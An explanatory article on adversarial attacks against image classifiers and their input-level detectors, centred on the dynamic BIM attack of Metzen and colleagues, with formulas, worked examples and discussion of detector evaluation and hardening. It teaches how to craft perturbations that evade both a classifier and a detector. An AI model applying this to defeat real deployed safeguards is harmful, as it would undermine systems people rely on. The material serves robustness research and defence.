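# Dynamic BIM and adaptive iterative attacks on input-level defences

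## What are iterative attacks and input-level defences?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Iterative attacks build such inputs in many small steps, recalculating the most damaging direction of change before each one. Input-level defences either reject a suspicious input or clean it before the model classifies it. An attacker who knows about the defence can try to defeat both it and the model at once. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) described an early attack of this kind, dynamic BIM, which extends the older basic iterative method (BIM). Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

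### Adversarial examples and the budget

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a probability for each class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a tiny change to those values can cause a misclassification. They started from a photograph that the network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon, with high confidence. Random noise rarely does this, because the effect depends on the direction of the change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

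The attacker finds that direction from the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a classifier the usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that class. A model that gives the true class 90% has a loss of about 0.1; at 10% the loss is about 2.3. In training, an engineer calculates how the loss changes with the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how the loss changes with the pixels. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$: one number for each pixel value, positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training relies on, computes all of these numbers in one pass.

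Without some limit the attacker could simply replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. The limit is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, and it needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change $\delta$. The two usual choices are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The maximum norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing three pixel values by (3, −4, 0) gives a maximum norm of 4 and a Euclidean norm of 5.

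Budgets under different norms are not comparable. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 1 is a change of size 1 under the maximum norm and about 55 under the Euclidean norm. This is why Metzen and colleagues could use budgets of 1 to 4 under the maximum norm and 20 to 80 under the Euclidean norm on the same images. Some papers also measure pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 on the second scale is a budget of 8 on the first. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 in most of their experiments because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all.

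### From one step to many

The simplest attack spends the whole budget at once. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one. This is the right choice under the maximum norm, because moving one pixel by the full $\epsilon$ does not reduce how far the others can move. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the maximum norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple linear classifier to an error rate of 99.9% with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on the 0-to-1 pixel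 scale.

For a linear model with two classes FGSM is exact. A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at the original image can mislead once the image has moved. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took smaller steps and recalculated the gradient after each. This is BIM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_n + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y)) \,\}.$$

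The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves per step. Clipping then pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original, or that has left the range a pixel can hold:

$$\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'\} = \min\{255,\; x + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x - \epsilon,\; x'\}\}.$$

Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and took $\min(\epsilon + 4,\, 1.25\,\epsilon)$ steps, or ten for a budget of 8. They chose the number of steps by rule of thumb, so that the attack could reach the edge of the budget without too much computation.

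A made-up classifier with two classes and three pixels shows what the extra steps buy. Let the pixels be (100, 50, 254), and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the changes that the attacker makes to them. The classifier computes a score

$$s = -0.5 + 0.3a - 0.1b + 0.1ab + 0.05c$$

and gives the wrong answer when $s$ is above zero. The cross-entropy loss here is $\log(1 + e^{s})$, which rises whenever $s$ rises, so the attacker can read the signs straight off the gradient of $s$, which is $(0.3 + 0.1b,\; -0.1 + 0.1a,\; 0.05)$. The budget is 3 and the BIM step size is 2.

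| | Signs of the gradient | Pixels before clipping | Pixels after clipping | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | | | (100, 50, 254) | −0.50 |
| FGSM, one step of 3 | (+, −, +) | (103, 47, 257) | (103, 47, 255) | −0.15 |
| BIM, step 1 | (+, −, +) | (102, 48, 256) | (102, 48, 255) | −0.05 |
| BIM, step 2 | (+, +, +) | (104, 50, 257) | (103, 50, 255) | +0.45 |

With the same budget, FGSM fails and BIM succeeds because they change the middle pixel differently. At the original input, darkening this pixel helps the attacker, but once the first pixel is brighter, the term $0.1ab$ reverses the effect. BIM therefore starts brightening the middle pixel at its second step, whereas FGSM has already used its full budget to darken it. In the second BIM step, clipping holds the first pixel at 103, the edge of the budget, and the third at 255, the maximum brightness.

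Real networks show a similar gap. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, using all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images. FGSM halved the share of correct top predictions even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets added little until $\epsilon$ passed 32, when the noise was starting to ruin the picture itself. BIM made finer changes and caused more misclassifications at budgets below 48. Neither method guarantees a misclassification on any given image.

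BIM also has a Euclidean form, which Metzen and colleagues introduced. Instead of taking the gradient's sign, it divides the gradient by its length and moves a distance $\alpha$ in that direction. If the result lies outside the budget, the attack projects it back to distance $\epsilon$ from the original.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same steps as BIM but usually starts from a random point within the budget, so the attacker can run it many times from different starting points and keep the most damaging result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. The two attacks are nearly identical in code. The attack library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD under the maximum norm with no random start.

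For each of five test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only the loss gradient would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is about the classifier's loss, so it doesn't cover an attacker who must also fool a second network.

### Rejecting an input or cleaning it

One way to resist these attacks is to change the classifier through adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. The weights then stay fixed. An input-level defence can instead leave the classifier unchanged and deal with each input as it arrives.

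A detector judges whether an input is adversarial and rejects it if so. The system then gives no answer, so it needs a fallback; Metzen and colleagues suggest that a semi-autonomous machine could hand control to a person. Purification alters the input to try to remove the attacker's change, then passes the result to the classifier, so the system always gives an answer. A crude method is to compress the image as a JPEG. More elaborate methods search for a cleaner version of the input by repeated optimisation, often using a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, measured seven purification methods and found that they took between 4 and 518 times as long as the classifier alone.

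Many detectors work from the classifier's internal features, the intermediate values its layers compute, rather than directly from the pixels. The detector of Metzen and colleagues is a small network that branches off from one of these layers and outputs a probability that the input is adversarial. They trained the classifier, froze its weights, and then trained the detector on equal numbers of clean images and their adversarial versions. On CIFAR-10, attaching the detector to a middle layer worked best against FGSM and BIM. The features at that layer are fairly abstract but still keep the full spatial resolution of the image.

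Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection schemes, including detectors that run statistical tests and a classifier with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. An attacker can still attack a detector that uses the classifier's internal features, because those features are a function of the pixels. Anyone who has both networks can compute how the detector's output changes with each pixel, just as they can for the classifier.

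### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, including whether the attacker has both networks. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but doesn't have its parameters or exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters.

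The more general terms white-box and black-box describe an attacker's access to the system. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. These terms do not correspond exactly to the more specific ones. The "static adversary" of Metzen and colleagues has white-box access to the classifier but no access to the detector. Carlini and Wagner call their limited-knowledge test a black-box attack, although the attacker knows the detector's design well enough to train a substitute and attack that.

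There is some dispute about how much an attacker should know about a defence when it is tested. Metzen and colleagues note that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, because users usually see a classifier's predictions, whereas a detector's output can stay inside the system. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, says there is "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and treats success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the system. The fact that a detector's output may be hidden is a fair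 reason to add a limited-knowledge test to a perfect-knowledge one, but not to test only against attackers unaware of the detector.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Detectability is a detector's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. Metzen and colleagues make one adversarial version of every test image and measure what share of the originals and altered copies the detector classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%, so a detector at that level has failed completely.

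The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector wrongly rejects. Detectability combines this rate with the share of attacks caught, so it can hide the fact that a detector rejects too many clean inputs to be useful. Carlini and Wagner found that two of the ten schemes they tested could catch 70% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images only by rejecting 40% of the clean ones. That is 65% accuracy on an equal mix, but rejecting two in five legitimate inputs would be impractical for a real service. The problem is worse in real traffic, where attacks are rare. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input will reject 9 attacks and 999 clean inputs.

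Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Nobody can measure it exactly, since that would mean finding the worst possible change to every input. Testers can only run the attacks they have, and a better attack might fool the system on more inputs, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 published models. In all but one case they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. Weak attacks can also make detectors look better than they are. When a system has a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier errs and the detector lets the input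 through, so testing with an attack that ignores the detector will overstate the detector's effectiveness.

### Three uses of the word "dynamic"

Some attacks could naturally be called dynamic because they change their step size as they run. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD attack halves its step size when progress on the loss stalls, whereas ordinary PGD keeps it constant. This adjustment responds to the loss under attack and does not require information about any detector.

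In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) use "dynamic" to describe a defence. Their method, dent, adjusts the system during use. For each batch of inputs, it updates a small part of the classifier and the amount of blur applied to the images to make the predictions more confident. In their own tests, dent raised the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%. This result calls for some caution, because Croce and colleagues retested nine other defences that optimise at test time and found that none significantly improved on static ones. They call such defences "adaptive", which can also cause confusion, because an adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence.

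The "dynamic" in dynamic BIM refers to the attacker's use of the detector. Metzen and colleagues call an attacker dynamic if the attacker can compute the detector's gradient as well as the classifier's and use both to choose the direction of each step. The step size stays constant, and the detector under attack may be fixed. Their "dynamic detector" is trained against such attackers and does not keep learning once in use.

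## How does dynamic BIM work, and what did its first test show?

At each step, dynamic BIM moves every pixel by a weighted combination of two directions, one that raises the classifier's loss and one that makes the detector more likely to classify the image as clean. Metzen and colleagues write of a "dynamic adversary" but don't name the attack, so "dynamic BIM" is a short label for their extension of BIM. Other papers use "dynamic" differently. Dynamic BIM changes only the pixels, whereas the "dynamic white-box attack" in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) also alters the values that pass between the network's layers, which requires access to the running model.

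### The classifier and the detector

The first test used a CIFAR-10 classifier, a 32-layer residual network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Metzen and colleagues trained it on 45,000 images and used another 5,000 to choose the best version. It classified 91.3% of the unaltered test images correctly.

This classifier starts with one convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Three groups follow, each with five blocks. The first group keeps the full grid of 32 × 32 positions, the second reduces it to 16 × 16 and the third to 8 × 8. The researchers tried the detector in five places: on the image itself, after the first layer, and after each of the three groups. For most tests they attached it after the first group.

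The detector has four convolutional layers of its own. It averages the last layer's output over all positions and converts the result into $p_{\text{adv}}$, the probability that the input is adversarial. The paper calls the detector relatively small, but the layer sizes imply about half a million weights, roughly as many as the classifier has. Training took 20 passes through the 45,000 images and their adversarial versions.

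Because the detector takes its input from the classifier's layers, an attacker needs the weights of both networks to compute its gradient.

### Combining the two gradients

The detector has a cross-entropy loss, like the classifier. For an input that really is adversarial, this loss is

$$J_{\text{det}}(x, 1) = -\log p_{\text{adv}}(x),$$

where the 1 is the label "adversarial". It is close to zero when the detector is sure that the input is adversarial and grows as $p_{\text{adv}}$ falls. An attacker who wants the image to pass as clean therefore tries to raise $J_{\text{det}}$, just as an attacker who wants a misclassification tries to raise the classifier's loss $J_{\text{cls}}$. Metzen and colleagues put the two aims into one objective to maximise:

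$$(1-\sigma)\, J_{\text{cls}}(x, y) + \sigma\, J_{\text{det}}(x, 1).$$

The weight $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and at 1 the attacker ignores the classifier.

The obvious next move would be to run BIM on this objective, taking the sign of its gradient at each step. The published update does something slightly different. It takes the sign of each gradient separately and then combines the signs:

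$$x_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{ x_n + \alpha \big[ (1-\sigma)\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}(x_n, y)) + \sigma \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}(x_n, 1)) \big] \Big\}.$$

The order of combining the gradients and taking signs matters when one gradient is much larger than the other. Suppose that at one pixel the classifier's gradient is +0.002 and the detector's is −0.5, with $\sigma = 0.3$. The gradient of the combined objective is 0.7 × 0.002 − 0.3 × 0.5, or about −0.15, so plain BIM would move the pixel down by a full step. The published update takes the signs first, giving +1 and −1, then combines them to get 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the pixel moves up by 0.4 of a step.

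The paper doesn't explain why it takes the signs first, but one possible reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1 - p$ as $p$ approaches 1. For example, a classifier might already misclassify an image, giving the true class a probability of 1%, while the detector is 99% sure that the image is adversarial. The factor $1 - p$ is then 0.99 for the classifier and 0.01 for the detector, so a plain weighted sum would push mostly towards more misclassification, which the attacker no longer needs, and hardly at all towards evading the detector. With separate signs, the detector's gradient keeps its full weight $\sigma$ however small it becomes.

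### What happens to a single pixel

Only two things can happen to a pixel in one step, leaving aside the rare case of a gradient that is exactly zero. If the two signs agree, the pixel moves by

$$\alpha\,[(1-\sigma) + \sigma] = \alpha.$$

If they differ, its movement in the classifier's direction is

$$\alpha\,[(1-\sigma) - \sigma] = (1 - 2\sigma)\,\alpha.$$

When $\sigma$ is below 0.5, every pixel moves in the direction of the classifier's gradient, but takes a smaller step if the detector's gradient has the opposite sign. At exactly 0.5, a pixel with conflicting signs doesn't move. Above 0.5, it moves in the direction of the detector's gradient.

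Metzen and colleagues tested the attack with a budget of $\epsilon = 1$ on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and a step size of $\alpha = 0.25$. A pixel with agreeing signs moves 0.25 per step and reaches the edge of the budget in four steps. A pixel with conflicting signs moves 0.10 per step at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 0.05 at $\sigma = 0.4$. If its signs never change, after ten steps it has moved the whole budget at $\sigma = 0.3$ and half of it at $\sigma = 0.4$.

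A made-up system with two pixels shows why this difference could matter. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the pixels. The classifier computes a score $s$ and is wrong when $s$ is above zero, and the detector computes a score $d$ and rejects the image when $d$ is above zero:

$$s = -1 + 0.9a + 0.6b, \qquad d = -0.1 - 0.2a + 0.5b.$$

Raising $a$ helps the attacker with both networks. Raising $b$ helps fool the classifier but pushes the detector towards flagging the input. Because both formulas are linear, the gradient signs never change. The table gives the result of ten steps with the paper's budget and step size.

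| $\sigma$ | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | Classifier score $s$ | Detector score $d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (BIM) | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | Misclassified, but rejected |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | Misclassified, but rejected |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.05 | Misclassified and accepted |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.10 | −0.30 | Classified correctly |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.70 | −0.80 | Classified correctly |

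Here $\sigma = 0.4$ works because the second pixel stops halfway. At 0.3 the pixel moves more slowly than in BIM but ends up in the same place, so the detector's gradient makes no difference to the final image.

In the actual test, however, $\sigma = 0.3$ did fool the detector. This must have depended on signs changing between steps, particularly the classifier's signs. At $\sigma = 0.3$, each step moves a pixel at least 0.10 in the classifier's direction, whatever the detector's gradient is. If the classifier's sign at that pixel stays the same for ten steps, the pixel ends at the edge of the budget. If this happened at every pixel, the result would be the same image that FGSM makes with a budget of 1, and the detector's gradient would have had no effect on it.

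Deep networks are not linear, so the classifier's gradient at one pixel depends on the values of the others. When some pixels change more slowly, the next intermediate image is different, and the classifier's gradient there can have different signs. This is how the detector's gradient affects the outcome at $\sigma = 0.3$, even though it can never reverse a pixel's direction by itself. This argument assumes ten steps, the number Metzen and colleagues give for BIM; they state no separate number for the dynamic version.

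### Why the step size matters

The researchers used a step size (α) of 1 for ordinary BIM and 0.25 for the dynamic version, because they "found a smaller α to be essential for this method to work". They don't explain why, so the explanation below is inferred from the update rule.

One likely reason is that large steps push pixels to the edge of the budget, which removes the compromise between the two aims. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, a pixel with conflicting signs moves 0.4 per step and reaches the edge in three steps. With $\sigma = 0.4$, it takes five steps. In both cases, by the tenth step the pixel has moved as far as one whose signs agreed throughout.

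In the two-pixel example, the attack succeeds with a step size of 0.25 for any $\sigma$ between about 0.38 and 0.47, but with a step size of 1 only for $\sigma$ between about 0.47 and 0.49. An attacker who tried $\sigma$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, as in the published test, would succeed at 0.4 with the smaller step but would find no working value with the larger one. An attacker could also check both networks after every step and stop once an image fools both, but the published update has no such stopping rule.

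Large steps may also make the gradients less useful. Each gradient describes how the network behaves near the current image, but with $\alpha = 1$ a single step can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. The images that fool both networks may occupy a region too narrow to find with steps that large.

The step was a quarter of the budget, which is not especially small. Torchattacks, a code library of attacks, uses the same ratio by default for BIM, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. The original step of 1 was large for a budget of 1.

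A step of 0.25 produces fractional pixel values, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole numbers. With a budget of 1, each pixel in such a file can only go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. Rounding a pixel that had moved by 0.5 could therefore undo the balance that the attack had found. Metzen and colleagues do not mention rounding. Their result applies most directly to an attacker who can feed fractional values to the classifier, rather than one who must submit an image file.

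### How well the detector caught fixed attacks

Before testing dynamic BIM, the researchers measured how well the detector caught attacks that were not designed to evade it. They used FGSM, both forms of BIM, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. At each step, DeepFool approximates the classifier with a linear one, finds the nearest boundary between two classes and moves the image there. It repeats this until the real classifier's predicted class changes.

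Metzen and colleagues measured detectability above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. DeepFool was the strongest attack on damage and detectability combined, followed by BIM and then FGSM. Attack versions that used the Euclidean norm were slightly harder to detect than those that used the maximum norm.

When the attacker ignored the detector, increasing the budget generally lowered the classifier's accuracy but made the attack easier to detect. Detection was already good at budgets too small for people to see any difference between the original and altered images.

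The best position for the detector depended on the attack. Against DeepFool, the deepest position, after the third group of blocks, worked better than the middle position used for FGSM and BIM. The researchers chose the position to suit each attack, so the high scores across all attacks come from detectors in different positions.

They also tested detectors on attacks the detectors had not been trained on. A detector trained on a small budget worked reasonably well against the same attack with a larger budget, but one trained on a large budget did poorly against a smaller one. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) found the same asymmetry in a detector that used saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences the classifier's output. The training data for such a detector should therefore include small budgets, since an attacker can always choose to make a smaller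 change.

Detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on BIM worked well against FGSM, but those trained on FGSM did not work well against BIM. Detectors trained on an attack under one norm worked well against the same attack under the other norm. Detectors trained on BIM did fairly well against DeepFool, but those trained on DeepFool did poorly against the other attacks.

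The same experiment on larger photographs gave a different pattern. The researchers used 10,000 training images and 500 test images from ten random ImageNet classes, and attached a detector to VGG16, an older network design, after the fourth layer that shrinks the grid. Detectors trained on DeepFool now worked well against every attack, with accuracies between 81% and 91%. However, a detector trained on the Euclidean form of BIM scored only 61% against the maximum-norm form. These differences make it hard to predict from one dataset which training attack will protect most broadly on another.

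Detectability on ImageNet was at least 85%, except against Euclidean BIM with its smallest budget, 400, where the detector did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 recognised the weaker version with 78% accuracy, so the altered images did contain a detectable pattern, and the first detector probably failed because of a problem in training.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that detection works because these attacks are regular. Many different changes to an image would usually fool the classifier, and if an attack chooses among them consistently, a detector can learn what those choices have in common. Natural images may lie close to a surface in the space of all possible pixel values, with the boundaries between classes almost parallel to it. A small step off the surface in the right direction would then cross a boundary, and a detector could learn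 to recognise images that have moved in those directions. The researchers present this as a possible explanation and do not test it directly.

### Testing dynamic BIM

The researchers returned to CIFAR-10 for the dynamic test. They ran dynamic BIM with a budget of 1 against a static detector, which is trained only on attacks that did not target the detector. They tried values of $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

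This test needs a different way of counting because an attacker with $\sigma$ close to 1 tries almost only to evade the detector, and the easiest way to do that is to leave the image unchanged. If the attacker did this for 1,000 images, the detector would receive 1,000 originals and 1,000 identical copies labelled adversarial. It would give each copy the same answer as its original, so exactly one answer in each pair would be right. Detectability would be 50%, as if the attack had defeated the detector, even though nobody had attacked the classifier.

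Metzen and colleagues therefore compared clean images only with altered images that the classifier got wrong. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri apply a similar rule in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (2019), because some of their altered images also failed to cause a misclassification.

With $\sigma$ at 0.3 and 0.4, the attacker could fool the classifier and the detector at once. The classifier's accuracy dropped below 30%, while detectability fell close to chance. Fixed attacks that lowered accuracy this much had given detectabilities above 80%.

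A little algebra shows how complete this failure is. Let $f$ be the false positive rate and $t$ the share of adversarial examples that the detector catches. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, detectability is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(1 - f) + t].$$

If $D$ is 50%, then $t = f$, so the detector rejects adversarial images as often as clean ones. Changing the attack does not alter the false positive rate, because the clean images stay the same. A detector that wrongly rejected 10% of clean images would therefore catch only 10% of successful attacks. If the attacker caused 700 of 1,000 images to be misclassified, about 630 of those would go undetected.

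By changing each pixel by at most one brightness level, the attacker could find many images that the classifier got wrong and the detector could not tell from clean ones. The detector therefore can't be recognising something that every adversarial example must have. The attacker had full access to both networks, so the test doesn't show how often someone without the detector's weights would succeed.

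### Dynamic adversary training

Metzen and colleagues also proposed a way to harden the detector, which they call dynamic adversary training. The ordinary method computes one adversarial version of each training image in advance, and the detector sees the same versions on every pass. The hardened method creates the attacks during training, in a repeated cycle:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
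2. Decide at random, with a probability of one half, whether to attack each image.
3. Draw $\sigma$ at random between 0 and 1, and run dynamic BIM against the classifier and the current version of the detector.
4. Adjust the detector's weights so that it separates the clean images from the attacked ones more accurately.

The same image produces a different attack each time training uses it, because the detector has changed since. Drawing $\sigma$ at random exposes the detector to attacks that concentrate on the classifier, on the detector, or on both to varying degrees. If training used only $\sigma = 0.4$, an attacker could look for another value that still worked.

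Training might never have settled, because the attacks change as the detector learns to recognise them. The detector could forget old kinds of attack while learning new ones. The researchers acknowledge this risk but report that training converged stably without careful tuning.

The resulting dynamic detector scored above 70% for every value of $\sigma$ tested, a large improvement on the static detector at $\sigma = 0.3$ and $0.4$. By the same formula, a detectability of 70% on an equal mix means that $t = f + 0.4$. A detector at that level would still catch only half of the successful attacks if it wrongly rejected 10% of clean images, and only 40% if it rejected none.

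The score is also harder to interpret at high values of $\sigma$, where few attacks succeed. The researchers do not report whether they reduced the number of clean images to match the number of successful attacks. If they kept 1,000 clean images and had 100 successful attacks, a detector that accepted every image would be right 91% of the time. The results at lower values of $\sigma$, where most attacks succeed, are therefore better evidence that the hardening worked.

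Metzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Training may have reduced the number of images that fool both networks, or it may have left those images scattered so irregularly that an attacker following gradients has trouble finding them. In the second case, a better search could still find them. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the attacker used only dynamic BIM.

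The hardened detector was trained on dynamic BIM, the same attack used to test it, so the test favoured it. An attacker could also combine the two losses differently, start from random points or take many more steps. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the detector with a stronger attack, but they trained their copy on attacks computed in advance, so their result does not show how well the hardened version would have held up.

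The test's budget of 1 is only an eighth of the default in Torchattacks, and it is hard to guess how raising it would change the results. Larger budgets made fixed attacks easier to detect, but they would also give a dynamic attacker more possible images to choose from. There is also no evidence on how dynamic BIM performs on larger photographs, because the researchers ran only fixed attacks on ImageNet.

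## Why are adaptive attacks harder to detect than fixed-step attacks?

A detector learns to recognise the images that its training attacks produced, which are a tiny fraction of the images that fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker searches the rest for images that the detector accepts. A high score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that few such images remain or that they are hard to find.

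### What a detector learns from fixed attacks

Let $A(x)$ be the image that a training attack makes from the clean image $x$. Training adjusts the detector to lower its average loss on both:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[-\log(1 - p_{\text{adv}}(x))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[-\log p_{\text{adv}}(A(x))].$$

This formula leaves out all the other altered images that would fool the classifier. Training raises the detector's output for them only if they happen to share features with the images the attack made.

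BIM produces only one of the many possible altered images around a photograph. With a budget of 1 and whole brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has three possible settings, leaving aside values already at their minimum or maximum. That gives $3^{3072}$ possible images, or more than $10^{1465}$. If only one in $10^{100}$ fooled both the classifier and the detector, more than $10^{1365}$ would still do so. Random guessing would have almost no chance of finding one, but an attacker can search for one using the gradients of both the classifier and the detector. Dynamic BIM did this and reduced detectability to near chance.

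A test with a fixed attack therefore measures only how often the detector rejects $A(x)$, but to withstand every adaptive attack, a detector has to reject all the misclassified images within the budget. A detector could score 100% on the fixed test and still accept at least one misclassified image within the budget around every photograph.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* that many detection methods require advance knowledge of which algorithm made the adversarial images, and do much worse without it. Their detector fits a boundary around the features of clean images, separately for each class and at two of the classifier's layers. It rejects inputs that score too far outside the boundary, with thresholds set to accept 95% of clean test images.

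This detector doesn't train on attacks, so it can't become too specialised in one of them and avoids a mismatch between training and test attacks. An attacker can still look for a misclassified image whose features fall inside the boundary. The attacks Zhao and colleagues list for their experiments, including FGSM and BIM, target only the classifier and don't search for such an image.

### What AUC measures

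Several of the studies below score detectors by AUC (also written AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold varies. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

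Suppose a detector gives three clean images scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three adversarial images scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial image has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of one clean and one adversarial image, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector gets four of the six images right, an accuracy of 67%.

AUC and accuracy can differ much more than this. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, a detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.999 against a weak version of PGD but an accuracy of only 50.4%. It gave the attacked images higher scores than the clean ones, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.001 would have caught more than 99% of the attacks. AUC measures how well the scores can separate the two groups, but using the detector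 also requires choosing a suitable threshold.

One detector in the same study failed against attacks that nobody had adapted to it. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, it recognised PGD images made with its own classifier with an AUC of at least 0.999. When the researchers made the PGD images with a different network, the AUC dropped to between 0.36 and 0, depending on the attack's settings. The equivalent test on CIFAR-10 gave a perfect AUC of 1, so this kind of mismatch doesn't always matter.

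### Where an attack stops

Where an attack stops can reveal it. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes. BIM-B runs for all its steps and pushes the image further into the wrong class. They used BIM-B because attackers usually prefer confident errors.

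One detection method measures the classifier's uncertainty. It classifies the same image many times, switching off random units in the network each time, and records how much the predictions vary. An image from BIM-A should produce high uncertainty because it lies near the boundary, where a small disturbance can change the class. BIM-B moves the image away from the boundary, which should make the predictions more stable and the uncertainty lower.

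Tuna and colleagues found that uncertainty closely followed the strength of an attack only where the attack was starting to change the prediction. Where the attack had little effect on the uncertainty or the predicted class, it worked better to measure how close the image's features were to those typical of its predicted class. Combining the measures gave AUCs of up to 0.99.

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can change when BIM stops, running it longer if the detector relies on uncertainty or stopping it sooner if the detector flags overconfident predictions. Combining several measures leaves fewer stopping points at which the attack passes all of them. However, the five attacks in this study were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, none of which adjusts its stopping point to the detector.

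### Detecting an attack by attacking again

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In one version, the attacker minimises

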